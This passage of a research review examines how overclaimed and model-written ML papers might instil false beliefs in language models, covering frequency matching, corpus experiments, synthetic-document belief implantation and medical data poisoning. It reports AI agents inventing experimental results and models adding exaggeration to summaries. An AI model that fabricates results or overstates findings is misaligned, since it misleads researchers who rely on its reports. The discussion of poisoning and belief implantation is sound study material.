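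When a paper claims that method A beats the baseline by 1.2 points, a computer can check the arithmetic and an agent can rerun the code. But readers take the claim to cover other seeds, datasets and model sizes, and no finite set of runs can prove that. Each run only adds evidence, and it costs money. Someone also has to judge whether the comparison was fair, since no formal rule defines equal tuning.

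Authors could make their claims easier to check by releasing the logs of every run, including failed runs and baseline runs. Readers could then see whether the reported numbers came from real experiments and whether the authors had reported only the best of ten seeds. Logs would expose much of the fabrication in MLR-Bench, but not claims that fail to hold on other datasets.

### The feedback loop

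Model-written papers could also pass errors from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model has learned from overclaimed papers that method A is much better than its baseline. Researchers who ask it for advice choose A more often, and the papers it helps write repeat the claim in their introductions. If an agent's experiment with A crashes and the agent invents a result, it will probably invent the one it expects, so the fabrication looks like independent confirmation. Developers then train the next model on these papers.

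Copying alone does not make this loop grow. As a simple illustration, let *h* be the share of human-written papers that repeat a false claim and *m* the share of all papers that models write. Suppose that models repeat the claim *k* times as often as the papers they learned from, and that each new model learns only from the latest round of papers. The share of papers with the false claim then changes from round to round:

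xₜ₊₁ = (1 − m)h + mkxₜ

If models write a share *m* of papers and overclaim at *k* times the rate of the papers they are trained on, and a share *h* of human-written papers overclaim, then the overall share of overclaimed papers settles at (1 − *m*)*h* / (1 − *mk*), provided *mk* is below 1. With *h* at 10% and *k* at 1, the overall share is 10% however many papers models write. With *k* at 1.5, it rises to only 11% if models write 20% of papers, but to 40% if they write 60%. If models are more sceptical than their sources, so that *k* is below 1, the overall share falls below *h*.

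The effect of training models on papers written with language models depends on whether models exaggerate what they read and how many papers they help write. Because a few models assist many authors, papers written with the same model may share its errors, and shared errors are harder to unlearn than scattered ones.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop. Models write a substantial and growing share of abstracts, and AI agents in 2025 often invented results. Gaddipati and colleagues warn of an "echo-chamber" in which AI reviewers approve AI-written papers that share their biases, but they did not test for one. None of these studies traces a false claim from a model into a paper and then into a later model.

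The available evidence on the variety of papers is mildly reassuring. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted a model cited slightly newer and less famous work than before, and more books. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers have grown more alike in topic since 2015, long before ChatGPT, and that the trend appears to have slowed slightly since 2021. Papers on varied topics with varied references could still repeat the same false claim about which optimiser is fastest. To detect this, researchers could choose a false method claim that one model produces and others don't, and check whether it becomes more common in papers written with that model's help and then in the answers of models trained on those papers.

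## How training turns repeated claims into beliefs

This feedback loop can occur only if a model that trains on an overclaim many times comes to believe it. Pretraining doesn't optimize beliefs directly, so a model's beliefs depend on which claims appear in the corpus, how often they appear, and how well they fit with the rest of it.

### What next-token prediction rewards

At each position in the corpus, the model pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the question of whether method A beats the baseline comes up n times in similar contexts. The text continues with "yes" k times and with "no" the other n − k times. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p every time, its total penalty is

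−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), so the penalty is smallest when p = k/n. The model's best probability for "yes" is therefore the frequency of "yes" in the texts, whether or not A really beats the baseline.

Real models come close to this when texts conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on two contradictory answers to the same questions. GPT-2 XL then gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 gave them 0.37 and 0.37. When trained on only one answer, the models gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

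Matching the texts usually leads a model to the truth. For example, most texts about the capital of France name Paris, and the few mistakes name different cities. Matching can lead to false beliefs when many texts share a mistake, or when people who got one result write more than people who got the other. Even if a model had learned that A's gain was inflated, it should still predict "1.2" in the abstract of A's own paper, because that number appears there. Predicting a paper well therefore doesn't prove that a model believes it, so researchers have to test belief separately.

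Overclaims differ from what are usually called hallucinations because the error is already in the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated pretrained model must invent some facts even if its training data contain no errors. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, the rate of invention is close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data. They found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that occur repeatedly. A much-cited claim about a method occurs repeatedly, so a model can reproduce it accurately and still be wrong about the method.

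Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because the training objective calibrates a model to its corpus. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), this calibration is a natural consequence of the objective, and pretrained models are often well calibrated until later training disturbs it. But if 90% of the texts on some question are wrong in the same way, a model that matches them perfectly will be badly calibrated about the world.

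Models do absorb errors from scientific text. One example is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers. Given snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Completing a snippet from a paper that contains the mistake is weak evidence of belief, for the reason just given, but these results do show that a rare error can persist across several generations of models.

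### Correct and false solutions in the same corpus

To test whether training favours the truth when texts disagree, researchers need to control which errors a corpus contains and how often they appear. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built such a corpus from 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a false one. Krestnikov trained models on this corpus from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

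In one of the two main versions, the false solutions contained random errors. In the other, they contained *coherent errors*, which follow one consistent rule across documents. For example, the solutions might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c.

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one and counts how often the model finds the correct one more probable. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased when an error can take several forms. Suppose half the texts give the correct answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that only matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer then wins every comparison only because the errors are divided among ten alternatives.

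Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the false solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

Every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so pure frequency matching would give a share of correct solutions of exactly 50%, however many forms the error could take. A higher share suggests a preference for the correct solution.

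| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the incorrect solutions contained random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions, nine points more than if it had only matched how often they appeared in training. The same model scored 87.4% on the usual test, which makes its preference for correct solutions look about four times as large. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, assigned 59.4% to the correct solutions.

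The low shares for smaller models are hard to interpret because these models waste probability on strings that never occurred in training, which could hide a small preference for the truth. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, even though its corpus contained no false rule, while a model with 86 million parameters gave it 99.7%.

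When the errors were coherent, models of all sizes gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one slightly less than 50% of the time. The share is below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. It moves closer to 50% when the solutions are the same length.

The contrast persisted on new problems in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against coherent ones. Krestnikov also tried a false rule that added one of ten fixed amounts to the answer, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. Models can learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43 and 45%. The correct answer still beat the false answer that the rule produced, so the models may have become less sure of the correct answer rather than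 shifted towards the false rule. Krestnikov's data fit both explanations.

### The withdrawn explanation and the exception

Krestnikov first explained the contrast in terms of compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and a model can store a consistent rule in little space but has to memorise random errors one at a time. On this account, models should favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress, and the more complicated a false rule is, the more probability they should give to the true answer instead.

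Two experiments seemed to confirm that complexity determines the models' preference, until Krestnikov applied the summed share, which compares the correct answer with all the possible false answers together. In the first, increasing the number of false rules for each type of problem from one to two raised the score on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's summed share stayed at about 48%. The second experiment added more and more arbitrary constants to a single false rule. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the possible false answers together. The models had failed to learn the complicated rule and had spread their probability over several wrong answers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim about complexity and now treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments.

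The simplest rule in that second experiment, which added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem and left the remaining steps correct, is the one exception to the main finding. The error is coherent, yet the correct solution got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which consistent errors go uncorrected.

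Frequency had a stronger effect than any of these preferences. When the false rule was in 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred it in 72% of comparisons. When the false rule was in 80%, the model preferred it in 90%. The larger model kept some preference for the truth when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four false solutions for each correct one, the correct share was 36%, well above the 20% that frequency matching predicts but still a minority.

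### Which kind of error an overclaim resembles

Applying these experiments to machine learning papers is an inference that nobody has tested. Best-of-many reporting, undertuned baselines and selective publication all tend to favour the new method, and the five optimisers in the earlier table all did worse in the re-evaluation than their inventors had claimed. In this respect, overclaims resemble coherent errors more than random ones. Random errors would exaggerate a method's advantage in some papers and understate it in others, so a model trained on many of them might still estimate the advantage about right.

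The resemblance is partial, since papers exaggerate by different amounts. Soap's published speedup was nearly right, while Sophia's mostly disappeared. A model is therefore more likely to learn that new methods are better than to learn a consistent amount of exaggeration. Krestnikov's exception also complicates the comparison, because a rule that adds a constant to one number and leaves the rest correct looks rather like an inflated gain.

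Overstated claims about methods are harder for a model to correct than wrong multiplications. A model can learn correct multiplication from other problems in the corpus and use it to work out the answer to a new one, but it can't work out from first principles that method A's real gain is 0.2 points. Unless other papers contain evidence about A, nothing in the corpus supports 0.2 over 1.2.

### Twenty favourable papers and two unfavourable ones

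Publication selection changes the frequencies that a model learns to match. Suppose 20 published papers honestly report that method A beats the baseline and two report that it doesn't. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 20/22, or 91%, to the claim that A beats the baseline.

Now suppose researchers write up every favourable result but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones. The two unfavourable papers then represent about 20 unfavourable experiments, so the experiments split about 20 to 20, and the next one has about a 50% chance of favouring A.

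Training pushes the model away from giving A a probability of 50%. Over the 22 papers, the total penalty (with natural logarithms) is 15.2 at 50%, but 6.7 at 91%. Although 91% fits the published papers better, it is a worse forecast for new experiments if half of them favour A, with a Brier score of 0.42 compared with 0.25 at 50%.

The underlying odds are the published odds multiplied by the rate at which researchers write up unfavourable results and divided by the rate for favourable ones. Here that is 10 × 0.1 = 1, or even odds. Readers can't work out these rates from the published papers alone.

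The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the best available data suggest a milder effect. A 2014 study by Franco and colleagues followed a set of social science experiments. About two-thirds of the null results were never written up, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, and strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up than null ones, according to *Dead Science Walking*. This implies that roughly 33% of null results and 93% of strong results were written up. At those rates, the 20 positive papers and two null papers in the example would represent about 22 and six experiments, so the right probability would be 78%, not 91%. That error is much smaller than the one the invented figure produces, but the bias may be worse in machine learning than in social science because a failed training run is easy to abandon and hard to publish.

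*Dead Science Walking* also defines an overall measure of the problem, the *null result gap*, which is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the paper estimates these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 points. The gap is about 35 points for cancer biology and 60 for drug discovery. These are rough estimates from fields with well-known replication problems, and machine learning has no equivalent figure.

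Repetition widens the imbalance. If five later papers repeat each favourable result and one repeats each unfavourable result, the model trains on 120 favourable statements and four unfavourable ones. A model that matches those frequencies would state the favourable result 97% of the time. Developers often remove duplicate documents from a corpus, but this would usually leave in sentences that restate a result in new words.

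### How deeply a false claim can take hold

A model might learn to repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between repeating a claim and relying on it. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which researchers train a model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim. They wanted to know whether developers could use the technique to control a model's beliefs for safety purposes, but their results also bear on how models come to believe falsehoods that nobody meant to teach them.

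For each of 24 false claims, the team wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, including academic papers, news articles and textbook passages. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the mixture. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

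Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth* in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
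- Internal representation is whether the model's internal activity treats the claim like a true statement. They tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

Putting a false claim in the model's instructions changed its answers, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Editing specific associations inside the model worked poorly throughout. Training on documents had a much deeper effect. Except with the least plausible claims, the trained models applied the falsehoods in practical tasks, usually failed to spot them in a text and often defended them in debate.

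The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning. None consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. This matters for research models because a developer might hope that longer reasoning would help a model correct a false belief about a method.

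### Why plausible falsehoods last

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to obviously absurd. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others misdescribed earlier events or were reasonable-sounding technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The egregious ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

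Training instilled the egregious claims least firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is likely because the true law is connected to much else the model has learned, so close examination reveals more contradictions than it would for a false claim about one sporting event.

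Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, since the probes may respond to other features of the generated documents.

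The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false claim before the extra training, measured by its choices between a true and a false option. This explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

A modestly inflated claim about a method is plausible in this sense. Real gains of 1.2 points are common, so a false one contradicts almost nothing else in the corpus. A claim that method A halves every error rate without any tradeoff would conflict with thousands of other results. If the pattern carries over to machine learning, which nobody has tested, ordinary exaggeration would produce more durable false beliefs than spectacular exaggeration.

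In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A result from one paper that 20 others repeat falls far short of that, so the finding may not apply to it, although a general claim, such as an old explanation of why batch normalisation works, might appear in thousands of texts. But the researchers usually had to overwrite something the model already knew. A model has no earlier belief about a method that is new to it, so fewer documents might be enough.

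With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document made the models much more likely to apply the claim in indirect tasks, but barely changed their answers to direct questions. Successful claims about methods naturally appear in many kinds of document, such as abstracts, surveys, blog posts, tutorials and code documentation. Consistency between documents also helped, but the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference.

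More pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to recognize plausible falsehoods. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models saw examples of obviously true and false claims and then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what merely sounded true.

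### Tests on scientific text

Nobody appears to have tested any of this directly on machine learning literature, but some experiments come close in one respect or another.

The closest evidence on scientific subject matter comes from medicine. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a popular training dataset by inserting false medical information. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that a small amount was enough to produce harmful models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

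In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, which is far more text than most individual method claims get. The attack also used deliberate misinformation, which may be more extreme or more concentrated than ordinary exaggeration.

Other studies test finished models, so they can reveal a bias but not its source. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes such a study, which nobody had run when the paper appeared in April 2026. Researchers would describe 200 to 500 completed clinical trials to language models without the results, and check whether the models overestimated the chance of success.

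Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoundnessBench* that 12 models approved, on average, 74% of the research proposals that reviewers had considered methodologically weak, although a stricter prompt made the same models reject most of the good ones. By contrast, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that five leading models were not generally biased towards optimism when they forecast the effects of 269 changes to machine learning programs. However, these were mostly small engineering changes, not published methods whose reputation the models could have picked up in training.

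### What later papers reveal about a method

The corpus also contains evidence against overclaims, because a method that performs best in its own paper appears in later papers as a baseline that other methods beat.

A's losses to later methods are not reliable evidence by themselves. C's inventors want C to win, so they may tune A too little, just as A's inventors did with their own baseline. Comparisons between methods in which the researchers have no stake are more useful. Suppose the papers introducing C, D and E each report results for A and A's original baseline, both retrained, and A leads by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 points. The average lead is 0.2, far below the 1.2 in A's own paper, and none of the three teams had much reason to favour either method.

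A longer series of papers allows another check, using only their published tables. In a hypothetical series, ten successive methods each claim to beat the previous one by 1.2 points, so the last should be 12 points ahead of the original baseline. If a table in the tenth paper shows a lead of only three points under the same conditions, the average real gain was 0.3 points, and most of the claimed progress was exaggeration.

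Training somewhat encourages a model to learn this information, because the penalty for poor predictions applies to A's lower scores in later tables as well as to the "1.2" in A's abstract. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such cross-checks can help. When the corpus linked different kinds of problem through verification steps, models of 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution to the coherent error in 60.5% of comparisons, up from about 51%. Krestnikov did not measure the summed share for this version, so the result is tentative.

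The evidence in later papers might not be enough, for several reasons. Authors often copy scores from the original paper instead of running the methods again, which repeats the overclaim in a table that looks independent. The newest methods, which a research model is especially likely to be choosing among, have no later papers yet. Methods that nobody uses as a baseline never get a second measurement. And the favourable claim is usually in plain words in an abstract, while the evidence against it is scattered across several tables and never stated as a conclusion.

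A model could also learn that a method wins in the paper that introduces it and loses in later ones, without concluding that the first paper is less reliable. This would minimise the training loss, but it leaves open which pattern the model follows when a researcher asks whether the method is worth trying. To answer well, the model would have to give less weight to what inventors report about their own methods.

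## Whether models learn which sources to discount

People who read many papers learn to ask where a result appeared, what its authors stood to gain and how they designed the comparison. Training a model to predict the next token does not teach these habits directly. A model might pick them up anyway, because knowing which sources turn out to be right helps it predict later text.

### Random tags that marked reliable statements

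*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The researchers gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz.

Each definition in the first stage carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers. For example, "abc" was defined as Socrates, but in the answers "abc" lived in the UK.

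The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions. When the team then asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. A research model would similarly need to predict "1.2" in the abstract of method A's paper while still doubting the number.

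The team calls the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the differences as "small but significant" and show their size only in graphs, averaged over 20 runs. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

The effect depended on several conditions:

- **Tag reliability.** A tag that was right half the time had no effect, and the gap grew as the tags became more reliable. At 95%, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad one, although the training questions contradicted the former and supported the latter.
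- **Model size.** Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew from there. This is partly because a model has to know that Socrates never lived in the UK before it can learn anything from the contradiction.
- **Position.** When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared for direct questions about names and was weaker for the other questions.

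The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, and the model did better on direct questions about names with these than with the reliable tag. This fits poorly with the idea that the model had learned which sources to trust. The team could not explain the result, though the reliable tag did come out ahead when they trained on both stages together. The two-stage experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to rank two familiar sources, but not that it will be cautious about an unfamiliar one, so it might give full credit to a new research group's first paper.

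The tags also had much longer track records than any laboratory has. In the first stage, each tag covered about 1,000 people, with five training questions per person, and the model trained on all of it 20 times. By comparison, Wen's team re-evaluated ten optimisers once.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with a similar result, and suggests that models infer a source's reliability from facts that appeared earlier in training. All these experiments used artificial data, and nobody appears to have reproduced the effect with the text used to pretrain real models.

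### Reliability as agreement with other text

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, later tested preferences that models already have. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, where one version might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on both versions and counted how often it then gave the facts in the newspaper-style version the higher probability. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

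Models preferred newspaper style to the style of novels 63.9% of the time and to that of social media 60.7% of the time. The figures for the style of scientific reports were similar, at 61.8% and 59.1%, and models preferred correct spelling to poor spelling 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family and reached 77.3% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

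To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how many other documents agreed with each group. When both groups had equal support, the model had almost no preference. When one group had more support, the model favoured that group's claims even about people for whom neither group's claims had support. The same method could undo existing preferences. The model preferred novels to newspapers after training in which nine documents supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers.

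In both sets of experiments, models learned to trust sources that agreed with the rest of their training data. This works well if the rest is mostly true. But suppose that ten papers report twofold speedups over a badly tuned AdamW, and one careful re-evaluation finds a speedup of only 1.1 times. Because the re-evaluation disagrees with the majority, a model could learn to discount it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model by providing "consistent-seeming" support.

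The later tables in which a method loses as a baseline would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger in machine learning papers. The preference for formal writing could also mislead models, because people often report failed reproductions in blog posts or complaints on a paper's code page, while the original claim appears in formal scientific prose.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

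Research models also read papers while they work. If a search returns two conflicting papers, the model has both claims and both sources in its prompt and can compare them before it answers. During training, the same two papers may be billions of tokens apart. Each changes the model separately, and the model may later be unable to tell which paper made which claim.

The tag experiments support this last point. In their standard format, a probe of the model's internal activity failed to identify which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. The model therefore probably learned less from the unreliable definitions during training, rather than looking up the tag when it answered. If so, telling a model to "consider the source" may not help with a claim that it absorbed in pretraining.

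A model can at least see the source of a claim when the prompt names it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting information about a fictional person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

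Repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt showed the same social media user's table twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of independent sources.

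A literature search can easily produce this kind of repetition. If five introductions quote method A's gain of 1.2 points and one re-evaluation reports 0.2, the prompt contains six documents but only two measurements. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and adding an instruction about credibility reduced the bias by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a model that reasons might do better.

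Models do worse when they have to distinguish good sources from bad ones of the same type. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a real news outlet had given a different number, and recorded how much they changed their answers. The size of the change correlated only weakly with the outlet's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were no better, and the correlation with reliability was also 0.03 for GPT-5, the newest.

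The models failed in two ways. When asked to rate the outlets first, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with actual reliability, so they knew something about the sources. But they then applied their own ratings inconsistently, scoring 0.46 where 1 would be perfect. Choosing between papers is more like this test than like choosing between a government agency and a stranger, because all the sources are papers.

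Models may not discount an unreliable source even when told how reliable it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests in which two models received a hint from a predictor and were told its accuracy. They moved substantially towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, or 0%, which should have counted against that answer. However, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned how much to trust their peers from a record of past interactions. A prompt that included an author's earlier claims and how well they held up might therefore help more than one that gave only a percentage.

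### What models know about retractions

A retraction is the clearest public sign that a paper has failed, so retracted papers are a good test of whether models learn from such signs. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific text, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the reading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, so an independent count would be useful.

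Models often fail to use the news of a retraction even when it reaches their training data. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open models without internet access each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

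All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guessing would have produced an overlap of about half a paper on average, so they weren't just guessing. They also falsely claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers about ordinary papers. But their explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Some of the failures may be due to how the models interpreted the question, since they often replied only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. A model with internet access could look up whether a paper had been retracted.

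Thelwall also asked the models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. They answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. The models can be sceptical, but they can't separate good papers from bad ones if they find clear errors in nearly all of them.

Models can use a correction if it is labeled. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The label almost stated the answer, and it was in the prompt, so this doesn't show what labels in training data would do. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) cites research suggesting that models may fail to unlearn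 a retracted finding even if the text marks it as retracted.

Retractions are at best a small part of the evidence about overclaims. Notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the retracted papers that Gracia matched, and many of the other notices concerned paper mills, manipulated images or plagiarism. A machine learning paper with an undertuned baseline would probably never be retracted, so a corpus contains even less explicit information about which of these papers failed.

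### How models treat overstated abstracts

The best test of whether exaggerated abstracts mislead models comes from medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that made cancer treatments look good even though the trials' main results were not statistically significant. An earlier team had rewritten each abstract without the exaggeration. In one pair, the original conclusion was that a treatment was "at least as effective" as the comparison treatment, while the rewritten conclusion was that it was not more effective.

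Each of 22 models rated the treatments' benefit from 0 to 10. Human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the exaggerated versions, and every model showed a larger difference. Many of the models could identify the exaggeration when asked. Average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Being able to recognise an overclaim evidently did not make the models discount it unprompted, though Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect.

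Models also pass exaggeration on. Their plain-language summaries of the exaggerated abstracts made the treatments look better too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that models can also add exaggeration of their own. The study looked for three changes: a finding about some patients restated as one about patients in general, a past result put in the present tense, and a description turned into a recommendation.

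The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. The models differed widely. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, while the Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions somewhat more likely.

These figures roughly indicate *k* in the earlier model of the feedback loop, the ratio of how often models repeat a false claim to how often it appears in the papers they learned from. Of 200 original abstracts, 54% had a broad conclusion. With a simple prompt, the share was 70.5% in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 52.5% in Claude 2's, which gives ratios of 1.3 and just under 1. The comparison is loose, because some broad conclusions are justified and the models were summarising a text they were given. But it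 suggests that *k* varies between models and can exceed 1. All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### Signs that a machine learning paper could carry

A model can learn to discount overclaimed papers only if something in their text distinguishes them from sound ones. Several features might do this, but nobody appears to have tested whether models learn any of them.

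*Missing code* is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, though it is easy to notice. Many sound papers come without code, and the four civil war papers had both code and leakage. Reporting only a *single run* is a more informative sign, since a lead without a measure of variation could easily be luck. But a paper that presents the best of ten runs as its only run looks the same as a paper that ran the experiment once.

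*Promotional wording* is useful as a cue because it appears in the abstract, beside the claim. Position may matter, because a model predicts each token from the text before it, and in the experiments a tag at the end of a statement had little effect. Details about seeds and tuning usually come many pages after the abstract. However, "state-of-the-art" is so common that it is weak evidence about any particular paper, and a language model can easily tone down the prose while leaving an inflated number unchanged.

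A feature that is more common in unreliable papers can still be nearly useless for judging individual papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 15.8% of retracted papers from 2024 used at least one of 12 words associated with language models, compared with 8.1% of published papers. But retractions are so rare that finding one of these words raises the chance that a paper has been retracted from about 1 in 1,800 to only about 1 in 940. An equally strong sign of overclaiming would be more useful, because overclaims are much more common than retractions, but a model that relied on it would still misclassify many papers.

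The most promising sign that a result should be discounted may be the authors' stake in the method. Papers routinely mark their own method with phrases such as "we propose" or a row labelled "ours", and later papers report the same method without that label and often with a smaller lead. This gives a model many chances to learn that results labelled "ours" tend to be inflated. But nearly every method paper has such a row, so the model would learn roughly the same discount for all of them, which can't correct a ranking like that of Muon and Soap. To correct the ranking, the model would also have to notice how carefully each paper had tuned its baseline, and the Sophia paper shows that even this sign can fail.

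## Testing what models believe about which methods work

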